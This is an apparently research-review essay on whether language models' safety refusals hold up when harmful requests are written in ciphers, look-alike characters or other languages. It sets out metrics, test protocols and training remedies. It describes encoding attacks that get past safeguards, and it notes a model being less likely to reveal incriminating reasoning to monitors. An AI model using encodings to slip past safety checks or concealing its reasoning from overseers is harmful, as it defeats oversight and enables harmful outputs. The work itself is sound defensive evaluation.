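Even a model trained to reason about policy can give different answers to the same request. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on policy-based reasoning written by larger models, then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests that a model had answered unsafely on a single attempt, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The unsafe responses usually contained reasoning too, so the model had learned to produce reasoning steps but did not always reach the right decision.

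Suppose that a model answers a given request unsafely with probability *u* on each independent attempt. The probability of at least one unsafe answer in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *u*)^*k*

With *u* = 0.1 and *k* = 8, this is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. A single refusal, such as the one in the o1 example, is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses reliably.

Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe answers to the model as it was before this training. They compared the model's internal vectors before and after training, at the last token of each response, and found them more similar for unsafe responses. Choosing the response with the least similar vectors out of eight cut the rate of harmful answers by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks, compared with sampling one response. Scores fell by 7.6% on school arithmetic and 11.4% on general knowledge questions, which is more than the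 "minimal" loss the paper describes.

The similarity could also arise because safety training mostly teaches refusals. A refusal will then differ from the older model's output almost by definition, and any compliant answer will be closer to that output. The method could therefore also favour refusing harmless requests. Ri and colleagues found that most of the existing methods they tested for making reasoning models safer had this side effect. The effective methods mainly made the models refuse more requests of every kind.

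All this evidence comes from small models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to train its own, far larger models, so their answers may be more consistent. However, Pathmanathan and Huang found that the inconsistency persisted in their models after a round of reinforcement learning.

### Asking a model to think in English

The idea of routing a request through English is older than reasoning models. In 2023, *All Languages Matter* added an instruction to ChatGPT's prompt to think in English and then reply in the user's language. The researchers tried it on three difficult categories of unsafe request (insults, crime and unethical behaviour) in four languages:

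| Language | Unsafe answers without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.2% | 7.7% |
| Russian | 13.0% | 2.7% |
| Japanese | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| French | 15.4% | 8.1% |
| Average | 16.8% | 9.7% |

The average fell by 42%, but Japanese hardly improved. The model did not have to write any English reasoning, so the result doesn't show that it translated anything. Any reminder to think might have helped, so an instruction to think carefully in the original language would have been a useful control.

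*Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, a small project published by the AI safety course provider BlueDot, describes safety training for a multilingual reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Translating both the prompts and the chains of thought in the training data made the model safer across languages than keeping the reasoning in English did. A model that reasons in the user's language may need examples of safe reasoning in that language.

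### Decoding first or working directly in the code

Whether reasoning helps with an encoding should depend on whether the model leaves the encoding while it reasons. Let *d* be the probability that it writes out a correct plaintext version before it decides. Let *ρ* be its refusal rate on harmful requests when it has done so, and *κ* its refusal rate when it has not. Its overall refusal rate in the code is

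P(refuses) = *d* × *ρ* + (1 − *d*) × *κ*

With invented values of *ρ* = 0.95 and *κ* = 0.40, a model that decodes 90% of requests first would refuse about 90% of all requests (0.855 + 0.04). If it decoded only 30% first, it would refuse about 57% (0.285 + 0.28). Reasoning helps by raising *d*, and only if *ρ* is higher than *κ*. Fu and colleagues' results are a reason to expect *ρ* to be below the refusal rate for openly stated requests.

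A model that always decodes first and one that always works directly in the code should react differently to the same changes:

| Change | Decodes into English first | Works directly in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Better understanding of the code | Refusal approaches the plaintext rate | Harmful compliance may rise |
| More refusal examples in English | Refusal rises in the code too | Little effect |
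| More reasoning steps | Refusal rises if they complete the decoding | Little effect |
| An instruction to reason only in the code | Refusal falls | Little effect |

In Li and colleagues' experiments with a learned code, English refusal examples barely helped a small model that stayed in the code, but writing each request out in English first removed most of the safety gap. The models that did this followed a fixed format and did not reason about policy, which suggests that decoding alone can restore much of the refusal. It is unknown whether Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet stayed in the code or wrote the requests out in English first in that study.

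Reasoning before the answer should help restore refusal most when the model can decode the text accurately, is allowed to reason in ordinary language, and has learned to apply its policy to the decoded text. It should help little if the model can't read the encoding, commits to answering before it decodes the text, or doesn't need to decode it at all.

The last of these could become more common as models improve. Many models can translate a rare cipher but can't reason well in it, so they must reason in English to give a useful answer, and their English safety training can then trigger a refusal. A model that is fluent in the cipher can skip the English. The chain of thought may not show whether it has done so. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls the content of its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

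## How to test whether refusal survives an encoding

A developer can test whether refusal survives an encoding without knowing how the model reads it. The test compares how often the model refuses harmful requests with how often it refuses similar harmless ones, first in plaintext and then in the encoding. Most published tests of encodings have used only harmful requests. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues show that a model that refuses nearly everything in an encoding gets an excellent score on such tests, even if its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. Of the 11 studies of encoded or otherwise rewritten requests they checked, only Handa and colleagues (2025) had reported how often models wrongly treated harmless requests in the same form as unsafe. One model did so up to 40% of the time.

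### The harm gap and the gap lost

Let *r*(harmful) and *r*(harmless) be the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. The harm gap is

*G* = *r*(harmful) − *r*(harmless)

It is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones. It is 0 for a model that ignores harm, whether that model refuses everything or answers everything. The gap lost is the difference between the gap in plaintext and the gap in the encoding:

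gap lost = *G*(plaintext) − *G*(encoding)

Very different models can have the same harm gap, so the gap is not a complete safety score. A model that refuses all harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones has a gap of 0.4, and so does a far more dangerous model that refuses 40% of harmful requests and no harmless ones. The two refusal rates should therefore always appear next to the gap.

The harmless requests also have to resemble the harmful ones. If they were all about cooking, a model that refused anything to do with crime would seem to detect harm when it was only detecting the subject. Zhang and colleagues used JailbreakBench, a public collection of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes. For example, it pairs a harmful request about defamation with a harmless one on the same subject.

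### Four models and one encoding

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main encoding replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, and a short template around the text identified the encoding. The table shows refusal rates as percentages. Each gap is the difference between the two rates, written as a decimal, so rates of 92% and 10% give a gap of 0.82.

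| Model | Plaintext: harmful | Plaintext: harmless | Gap | Look-alikes: harmful | Look-alikes: harmless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 0.82 | 99% | 99% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 0.81 | 91% | 30% | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 0.79 | 93% | 48% | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% | 1% | 0.37 | 91% | 63% | 0.28 |

A test of refusal under an encoding needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Under the encoding, Llama refused harmful requests more often than any other model, but it refused harmless ones just as often, so its refusals provided no information about harm. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests than Llama but answered 70% of the harmless ones. If the test had included only harmful requests, the encoding would seem to have made Mistral much safer, because its refusal rate on them rose from 38% to 91%. But its refusal rate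 on harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 63%.

With 100 requests of each kind, every gap has a margin of error. For Qwen under the encoding, the usual 95% interval is

0.91 − 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.61 ± 0.11

or roughly 0.50 to 0.72. The two variances add because the harmful and harmless requests are separate samples. This formula gives intervals that are too narrow when rates are close to 0 or 1. For Llama it gives ±0.03, and a method designed for extreme rates gives about ±0.05. Llama and Qwen are much too far apart for this to matter.

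On encoded harmful requests, the four models' refusal rates differed by at most 0.08. To see how much of that could be chance, Zhang and colleagues simulated four identical models answering the same 100 requests. The simulated models' rates typically differed by 0.04, and by more than 0.07 only about 5% of the time. So the encoded harmful requests barely distinguished the four models, although the same requests in plaintext had produced a range of 0.57. On encoded harmless requests, the models' refusal rates differed by 0.69, where chance would typically produce a difference of 0.08.

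Llama and Tülu were built from the same pretrained model, so the difference between their encoded gaps (0.00 and 0.45) must come from post-training. This means pretraining doesn't make a gap of zero inevitable.

Differences in how well the models decoded harmful and harmless requests don't explain the results. Zhang and colleagues had originally measured decoding only on harmful requests, so they ran the models again to compare the two kinds. Three of the four models decoded both about equally well. Tülu decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones, a difference too small to explain its results. The harmful requests were also slightly longer, but comparing requests of similar length changed each model's gap by at most 0.024.

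Every model refused close to 100% of encoded harmful requests, so the refusal rate had little room to rise further. The encoding may have made the models treat harmful and harmless requests alike, or it may have made them more cautious about everything while they kept some sensitivity to harm that the refusal rate couldn't show. A measure with more than two grades, such as how firmly the model refuses, might distinguish these possibilities.

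### Separating the template from the characters

An encoded prompt differs from plaintext in both its unfamiliar characters and the template that announces them. To separate their effects, Zhang and colleagues added a third condition with the same template around ordinary text. Applying Wei and colleagues' distinction between mismatched generalisation and competing objectives requires this kind of control. Each cell gives the harm gap, followed in brackets by the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, all from a new run of the three conditions.

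| Model | Plaintext | Template around plaintext | Template and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 (93%, 10%) | 0.16 (99%, 83%) | −0.01 (98%, 99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 (93%, 11%) | 0.80 (92%, 12%) | 0.55 (88%, 33%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 (96%, 16%) | 0.52 (98%, 46%) | 0.43 (93%, 50%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.36 (37%, 1%) | 0.48 (60%, 12%) | 0.27 (91%, 64%) |

The gap lost is the sum of a template effect and a character effect:

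*G*(plaintext) − *G*(encoding) = [*G*(plaintext) − *G*(template)] + [*G*(template) − *G*(encoding)]

For Llama, the gap shrank by 0.84, with 0.67 of that coming from the template alone and 0.17 from the characters. For Qwen, it shrank by 0.27, with 0.02 from the template and 0.25 from the characters. Tülu resembles Llama, with 0.28 of its 0.37 coming from the template. For Mistral, the template seems to have widened the gap and the characters narrowed it, though the widening is within the margin of error.

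A developer who compared only plaintext and encoded prompts would blame the encoding in every case. For Llama, the developer would then probably choose the wrong remedy, such as more training on look-alike characters, when the main problem is that the model refuses harmless requests that come with an announcement about encoding.

The split has a weakness that Zhang and colleagues do not discuss: it depends on the order of the two steps. Once the template had reduced Llama's gap to 0.16, the characters had very little left to remove. They might have removed most of the gap by themselves if they had come first. A fourth condition, with look-alike characters and no template, would settle this, and it is feasible here because a model can read look-alikes without an explanation. (For a newly invented code it isn't, since the model needs the rule.)

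In the third condition, the template also described the text as encoded when it wasn't, and some refusals may have been reactions to that mismatch. A more neutral control would use a template of similar length that asks the model to process a passage of text without mentioning encoding.

### What a judge counts as a refusal

Another language model, GPT-5 mini, decided which replies were refusals. Its instructions were to count a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the request or was unrelated to it. This causes errors because models often respond to encoded text by copying it back, which isn't a refusal. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge 1,500 constructed replies that contained only the encoded request, and it classified every one as a refusal. When they added the encoded request to the end of normal replies, the refusal rate changed by at most nine percentage points, so the judge was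 fairly reliable when a reply had other content.

They recalculated each harm gap without the echoes and did not rely on any gap that moved by more than its own margin of error. Llama's replies on look-alikes included 11 echoes for one kind of request and 26 for the other. Removing them moved the gap by 0.002, well within its margin of error.

This check guards against errors in the gap better than errors in the rates. Two other language models labelled a sample of 200 replies. From those labels, Zhang and colleagues estimated that 63% or 49% of the replies the judge counted as refusals, depending on the labeller, were really echoes or irrelevant replies. These figures cover several encodings, so they may overstate the problem for look-alikes. Even so, "Llama refused 99% of harmless requests" should be read as "Llama failed to help with 99% of harmless requests". Refusals have different causes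 from echoes and irrelevant replies. The check also rejected encodings with large gaps slightly more often than those with small ones, so the remaining results look somewhat worse than the full set would.

Judges can also make the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues used a separate judge to detect successful attacks, but it reported success on 61% to 70% of harmless plaintext requests, which contained no attack. It was mostly measuring whether the model had answered. They discarded its results, so the study has refusal rates but no harmful-compliance rates. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) studies a related shortcut in filters that check replies, which are more likely to accept harmful text when it contains a phrase that sounds like a refusal.

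Zhang and colleagues list 12 faults they found in their own testing, six of which made models look safer than they were. Many faults have this effect because a failed measurement usually produces no harmful answer. Echoes and garbled text, for example, both look like refusals. Researchers will look for a bug after a worrying result, but few do when a safety test shows no problem.

### Why refusal rises in some studies and falls in others

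Near-universal refusal seems to contradict studies in which harmful compliance rises under an encoding. Li and colleagues found large increases in compliance when requests used a learned code, including in Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the Llama model that refused almost everything written in look-alike characters.

The main difference is how useful the models were in each encoding. Llama 3.1 helped with only 1% of the harmless look-alike requests, so it was unlikely to help with harmful ones. Li and colleagues trained their models in the code until the models answered most harmless requests in it. In their plot of a Llama 3 8B training run, usefulness and harmful compliance in the code both rose steeply from near zero, while harmful compliance in plaintext stayed low.

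The models in Zhang and colleagues' study could usually decode look-alike text when asked, so the difference between the two groups wasn't simply that one could read its encoding and the other couldn't. But decoding a sentence is easier than recognising it as a request and answering it. Look-alikes also take about four times as many tokens per character as ordinary English, and the models probably had little practice answering anything in that form.

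Scoring rules also affect the results. Zhang and colleagues count an irrelevant reply to a harmful request as a refusal, while Li and colleagues count harmful answers directly. A model that often replies with nonsense could therefore have a high refusal rate under Zhang and colleagues' rules without having learned to refuse anything.

A second encoding, mathematical bold letters, shows both patterns within one study. These are special characters that look like bold type, and three of the four models decoded them perfectly. The table compares them with look-alikes in the same format as before, using results from another new run.

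| Model | Look-alikes | Mathematical bold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 (99%, 99%) | 0.18 (59%, 41%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.59 (92%, 33%) | 0.77 (86%, 9%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.42 (93%, 51%) | 0.38 (44%, 6%) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.25 (91%, 66%) | unreadable (100%, 100%) |

In bold letters, Llama and Tülu refused far fewer harmful requests than in plaintext (59% and 44%, down from 92% and 95%). Tülu is the clearest case of the familiar weakening of refusal, because it answered nearly all the harmless requests and more than half of the harmful ones. Qwen's gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests was almost as large in bold letters as in plaintext. Mistral refused every request, harmful or harmless, because it could not decode the bold letters.

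Llama's loss of its whole gap under look-alikes is therefore a result for one model with one encoding, and it doesn't show that encodings in general destroy a model's sensitivity to harm. The four models' average may not be typical either, because only these two of the seven encodings that Zhang and colleagues tried were both readable and free enough of echoes on more than one model.

Together, the studies suggest a rough sequence. A model that can't read an encoding gives no useful answers in it. A model that can read it but isn't used to it may refuse, echo or misunderstand most requests, harmful or not. As the model becomes fluent, it answers more of everything, including harmful requests, unless its refusal has carried over too. No study has followed one model through the whole sequence, and Qwen's results show that a model can be fairly selective without special training in the encoding.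 But if the sequence is right, a high refusal rate in one model could disappear in a more capable model from the same developer.

### What post-training changed in Tülu 3

Comparing different companies' models can't show which part of training matters, because the models differ in many ways. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because the Allen Institute for AI released a checkpoint after each post-training stage. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as maths solutions. Zhang and colleagues tested the checkpoints on the same requests in plaintext and in look-alikes.

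| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintext: harmful | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Plaintext: harmless | 45% | 17% | 16% |
| Plaintext gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Look-alikes: harmful | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Look-alikes: harmless | 79% | 61% | 48% |
| Look-alike gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Gap lost | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

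From the first checkpoint to the last, the gap rose by 0.25 in plaintext and by 0.26 in look-alikes, so the difference between the two gaps barely changed. The 95% interval for the look-alike increase is 0.14 to 0.38, so the improvement under the encoding is real.

A test with only harmful requests would have missed all of this. Refusal of encoded harmful requests went from 99% to 94%, with five requests changing from refused to answered and none changing the other way. If each change had been equally likely in either direction, five out of five in the same direction would occur with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, which is weak evidence of any change. With two other encodings, refusal of harmful requests fell considerably while the harm gap rose, so a harmful-only test would have suggested that post-training made the model less safe. (Those encodings produced too many echoes for the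 exact figures to be reliable.)

Almost all of the improvement came from answering more harmless requests. Tülu's training data included harmless requests chosen to reduce over-refusal, and the greater willingness to help carried over to look-alike text. The results provide little evidence about whether learning to refuse also carries over, because the model already refused nearly all harmful requests after the first stage.

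I would put less weight than Zhang and colleagues do on the claim that the distance stayed the same. They call it a measured cancellation of two large changes. If we treat the eight refusal rates behind the comparison as independent, the 95% margin on the change in gap lost is about ±0.19. The true margin is probably smaller because the checkpoints answered the same requests, but the distance could still have narrowed or widened moderately. It is safer to conclude that this recipe left a substantial gap under the encoding and didn't clearly reduce the shortfall.

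Zhang and colleagues withdrew their claim that post-training was restoring the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless requests in encoded text after they added a plaintext condition. They had based the claim on refusals of encoded harmless requests, which fell from stage to stage. Refusals of harmless requests fell by about as much in plaintext (29 points, against 31 in look-alikes).

### A protocol for developers

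A useful test begins with harmless questions from established benchmarks, such as the school-science and arithmetic questions that Li and colleagues used. The developer encodes the questions and records how well the model decodes them and how many it answers correctly. Decoding scores should accept near matches. When Zhang and colleagues stopped requiring exact matches, 328 replies from two models changed from failures to successes. If the model can't decode an encoding, the developer should report refusal in that encoding as unmeasured.

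The next step is to run harmful requests and matched harmless ones in three conditions: plaintext, template around plaintext, and template around encoded text. All six sets of replies should come from the same version of the model with the same settings, because even small changes in how a computer groups its calculations can alter the output. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a run with all deliberate randomness removed from the models' output, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical. Between 1% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts changed, and harm gaps moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

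JailbreakBench already supplies matched pairs, so nobody needs to write or publish new harmful requests. Another option is XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues built to measure over-refusal. Its 450 prompts pair harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that resemble them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes models well. That rating applies to plaintext, and models that all do well there may still differ on encoded prompts.

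One hundred requests per set is enough to detect a collapse like Llama's but not a small loss. If both refusal rates are near 50%, the margin on a harm gap is

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of requests of each kind. This gives about ±0.14 for 100 requests and ±0.07 for 400. The gap lost combines four rates and has a larger margin still, up to about ±0.20 with 100 requests. A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model should therefore combine several benchmarks. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle: a full set of conditions for one of Zhang and colleagues' models took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single processor.

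If the model may answer in the encoding, a program should apply the inverse rule *T*⁻¹ to the encoded parts of its replies before anyone judges them. A language model is a poor substitute, because it may refuse to decode harmful text or quietly repair a garbled answer until it looks useful.

The judge needs at least four categories: helpful answers, refusals, echoes, and irrelevant or unintelligible replies. The developer can catch the errors described earlier with two easy checks. The first is to give the judge bare encoded text, which it should label as an echo. The second is to give it ordinary answers to harmless questions, which it should not label as harmful. People should also read a sample of the replies from every condition.

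With comprehension and both refusal rates in hand, the main patterns are fairly easy to interpret:

| Decodes the encoding | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Often | Often | The test says nothing about refusal |
| Yes | Often | Often | The model reacts to the form of the prompt |
| Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Refusal has not carried over |
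| Yes | Often | Rarely | Refusal has carried over |

The third condition then shows whether a reaction to the form comes mainly from the template. A loss of refusal matters more in an encoding where the model can do useful work. Li and colleagues recommend that developers test safety in any encoding in which a model keeps substantial utility, and publish the change in utility next to the change in safety.

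A test must include some encodings that were kept out of training entirely, or it will measure only what the developer has already fixed. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a small safety filter tested on Russian text, including text rewritten as if typed with the wrong keyboard layout. An early version of the filter had trained on a similar rewriting that treated only a few letters differently, but it still missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in this test. After the developers made the two rewritings match and rebalanced the training data, the filter missed 12.5%. That is a real improvement, but the filter has now trained on the encoding used in the test, so the lower figure can't predict how many requests the filter would miss in a new encoding.

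Tests of filters also need harmless requests, to measure how often a filter wrongly flags them. This filter flagged 1.6% of ordinary harmless requests and 13.9% of rewritten ones. During development, changes that made it miss fewer rewritten harmful requests repeatedly made it flag more rewritten harmless ones, and vice versa.

Test requests can leak into the design when they are also used to choose its settings. Zhang and colleagues set every threshold and selected their encodings using the same 200 requests on which they reported results. They acknowledge this and propose choosing the settings on one collection and reporting results on another, which a developer can do from the start.

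Refusal is only one of the behaviours safety training is meant to produce. Li and colleagues also found more sycophancy and more stereotyped answers in their encoding, so a full test should cover behaviours like these. A stereotype test should also count answers that go against the stereotype, to separate bias from simple errors.

The developer should repeat the whole test after fine-tuning and for each new model, because a fine-tuned or new model may be fluent in an encoding that the earlier one couldn't use. The old results would then be out of date.

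### What developers and evaluators report now

System cards, the documents developers publish with new models, now often report both how a model responds to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics, but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Its card for Claude Opus 5 reports safe replies to most harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A reader would need both rates for encoded requests, with the plaintext rates as a baseline, to learn whether refusal survives an encoding.

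A test of encodings should also state whether the model had safety instructions in its system prompt (standing instructions that a developer puts before the conversation). On Anthropic's own chat website, such instructions improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harm, so a model may behave differently when a customer uses it without them.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations. The index uses both harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, so that a model can't get the highest score by refusing everything. One evaluation checks whether refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques, and the company plans to use more sophisticated techniques in later versions.

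The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, and gives refusal more weight. If the combination is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

*S* = *w* × *r*(harmful) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *r*(harmless))

With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the combined score is (1 + *G*)/2, so it would rank models exactly as the harm gap does. A larger *w* rewards blanket refusal more. With an illustrative weight of 0.7, Llama's results on look-alikes would score 0.70 and Qwen's 0.85, although their harm gaps are 0 and 0.61. Extra weight on refusal is defensible for the harms in the index, which have almost no legitimate use. But even if the adversarial techniques include encodings, a combined score can't show how a model behaves in any particular encoding.

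Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open models locally without safety filters. This reflects how someone could use each kind of model in practice. It also means a refusal from a proprietary service may come from a filter rather than the model.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another public record of safety tests, reports how often a single attack gets past a model's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. In the chemical tests, an attack succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. These rates cover only harmful requests, so they don't show whether a model recognises dangerous chemistry or refuses chemistry in general. A developer might reasonably accept some over-refusal for weapons that could kill many people, but its customers would still want to know how much.

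None of these headline figures is a harm gap for a named encoding. A company that wants to know that gap before it deploys a model would have to ask the developer or run the six sets of requests itself.

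## Training and monitoring that can narrow the gap

The simplest remedy for narrow safety data is to broaden it. Li and colleagues added refusals written in their learned code, which removed most of Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests in that code. Other remedies change how a model learns to refuse, monitor its activations, check fine-tuned copies of it, or remove some of its weights. They differ most in whether the developer has to know the encoding in advance.

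### Safety data in more languages

For natural languages, *How I Aligned Your Model* uses templates to get around models' refusals to translate harmful prompts. A language model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled blanks, much as "How do I bake bread for a wedding?" could become "How do I bake FOOD for an EVENT?". It then translates the sentence, which is no longer harmful, and fills the blanks in the new language. It uses harmful words to create requests that a model should refuse, and harmless words in the same blanks to create matching requests that a model should answer. The method produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English prompts, and a separate test set covers 60 languages.

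The researchers fine-tuned several open models on refusals, answers to harmless requests and general instructions, then applied direct preference optimisation. The table shows percentages before training, after fine-tuning and after preference optimisation. The two safety columns are averages over the non-English languages in the test set.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | School arithmetic |
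|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

Harmful compliance fell in all three models, but Olmo mostly became more reluctant to answer anything sensitive. If every non-harmful reply to a harmful request counts as a refusal, Olmo's harm gap barely changed, from 0.76 to 0.77, while Llama's rose from 0.80 to 0.93 and Apertus's from 0.79 to 0.92. These over-refusal figures may be too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample.

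As in the Tülu 3 pipeline, preference optimisation reduced over-refusal, because about 91% of the preference pairs taught the model to answer harmless requests. All three models lost between 7 and 16 points on arithmetic. The researchers think the quality of the general instructions in the mixture may be the cause.

The improvement carried over to 16 test languages that were not in the training data. Llama's harmful-compliance rate fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in these languages, and from 16.0% to 2.0% in the trained ones. But Apertus's rate fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu, which was not in its training data, and Olmo's rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though Amharic was one of the training languages. Perhaps the original Olmo model knew too little Amharic to give a harmful answer.

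### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation needs no written answers at all. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the same model. The student receives only a harmful request *x*′ in, say, Bengali. The teacher also receives the English version *x* and an instruction *c* to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training changes the student so that its next-token predictions move closer to the teacher's. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens, it minimises

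(1/*n*) Σ *w*(*t*) × KL( *p*(student | *x*′, *y* so far) ‖ *p*(teacher | *x*′, *x*, *c*, *y* so far) )

KL measures how far apart two predictions are. The weight *w*(*t*) concentrates training on the tokens that matter most for refusing:

*w*(*t*) is proportional to (1 − *H*(*t*)/log *K*) × (1 − *p*(student gives the teacher's top token))

*H*(*t*) is the entropy of the teacher's prediction over its *K* = 32 most likely tokens, which is low when one token clearly dominates. The weight is therefore large where the teacher's prediction is confident and the student would probably produce a different token. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the tokens that GPT-4o labelled as determining whether an answer was safe had higher weights on average.

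The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests covered these and six other languages. Llama 3 8B's average failure rate on MultiJail fell from 21.2% to 2.0%, compared with 8.4% after ordinary preference optimisation. In Swahili, which was not in the training data, the failure rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%.

Qwen3 8B's average failure rate fell less, from 21.7% to 10.0%, but most of the remaining failures were not harmful. Qin and colleagues also count unintelligible and irrelevant replies as failures. In Swahili, the trained model failed 67.6% of the time, with 61.0% of its replies invalid and only 6.7% unsafe. Its average failure rate over the other nine languages was about 3.6%.

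These failure rates cover only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the harm gap grew. Llama kept its scores on general knowledge and arithmetic, so it doesn't refuse everything, but it may still refuse harmless questions about crime or medicine.

The results depend heavily on what the teacher receives. When Qin and colleagues gave it a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, Llama's failure rate fell only to 11.6%, and its general knowledge score dropped from 48.2% to 18.6%. They suggest that the student learned a shortcut from the supplied refusals rather than the judgement behind them.

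The same method could in principle train refusal in a code. The teacher would receive both the coded request and its plaintext, while the student would receive only the coded request. A program can produce such pairs exactly and with almost no effort, whereas Qin and colleagues had to rely on good translations. The model would still need to be able to read the code, and the developer would need to know what the code was.

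### Codes that nobody has invented yet

No developer can list every encoding, because letter substitution alone allows 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, different ciphers. Training on known encodings can therefore protect against new ones only if the model learns something more general than the specific encodings it was trained on.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests in ten new codes makes ten more forms of text familiar. The model could still follow the narrow rule, "refuse what is harmful and looks familiar", with a longer list of familiar forms, or it could learn to judge what the text means after decoding. As the list grows, the general rule should become easier to learn relative to a separate exception for each code.

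The results on unseen languages are encouraging, but these languages are an easy case because the models were probably pretrained on most of them and learned to link them to English. By contrast, training an early version of the Russian safety filter HiveTraceGuard-Pro on one form of rewritten text gave it little protection against a very similar form. The filter was small, so a large model might generalise better.

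A direct test would train one model on refusals and harmless answers in several codes, then measure its harm gap in a new code that it can read. The harmless answers are essential because if every coded training example were a refusal, the model could learn to refuse anything in code.

### Training on reasons

Another approach is to teach a model the reasons for behaving in a certain way, in the hope that it will apply them in cases the training examples don't cover. Deliberative alignment does this by teaching the model the text of a safety policy.

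In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested related methods on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a different task from acting well. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits.

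The last result is a reason for caution when training and testing on the same fixed set of encodings. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Neither finding is about encodings, which neither team appears to have tested. A new situation described in English is also different from a familiar one described in a cipher. This training, like reasoning before the answer, should help most when a model first decodes the request into ordinary language.

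### Reading activations instead of text

A text filter can't assess the content of a message in a cipher it can't decode. A probe reads the activations of the model that is answering. If that model has decoded the text, its activations should contain some of the meaning, whatever characters the user typed. A probe also needs little extra compute, because the model has already computed the activations.

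He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, designed a probe for conversations about chemical and biological weapons. At each token *t*, it computes a score from the activations *ψ*(*t*) of all layers:

*z*(*t*) = *W* · *ψ*(*t*) + *b*

In training, the probe averages these scores over every run of 16 consecutive tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest averages. Earlier probes gave most weight to a few high-scoring tokens, so the name of a pathogen in a biologist's ordinary question could trigger them. Requiring several passages to score highly makes such false alarms less likely.

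The results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the score that Li and colleagues used for their probes: how often a harmful example ranks above a harmless one, with 50% for chance. He and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.1 8B with five character-level ciphers that the model couldn't originally read. The AUROC was about 60%, close to chance. After the model had learned the ciphers through fine-tuning, the AUROC rose to 98.85%, against 99.90% for plaintext, without any retraining of the probe. (The paper gives 98.85% in one place as a minimum and in another as a maximum, so the spread between ciphers is unclear.)

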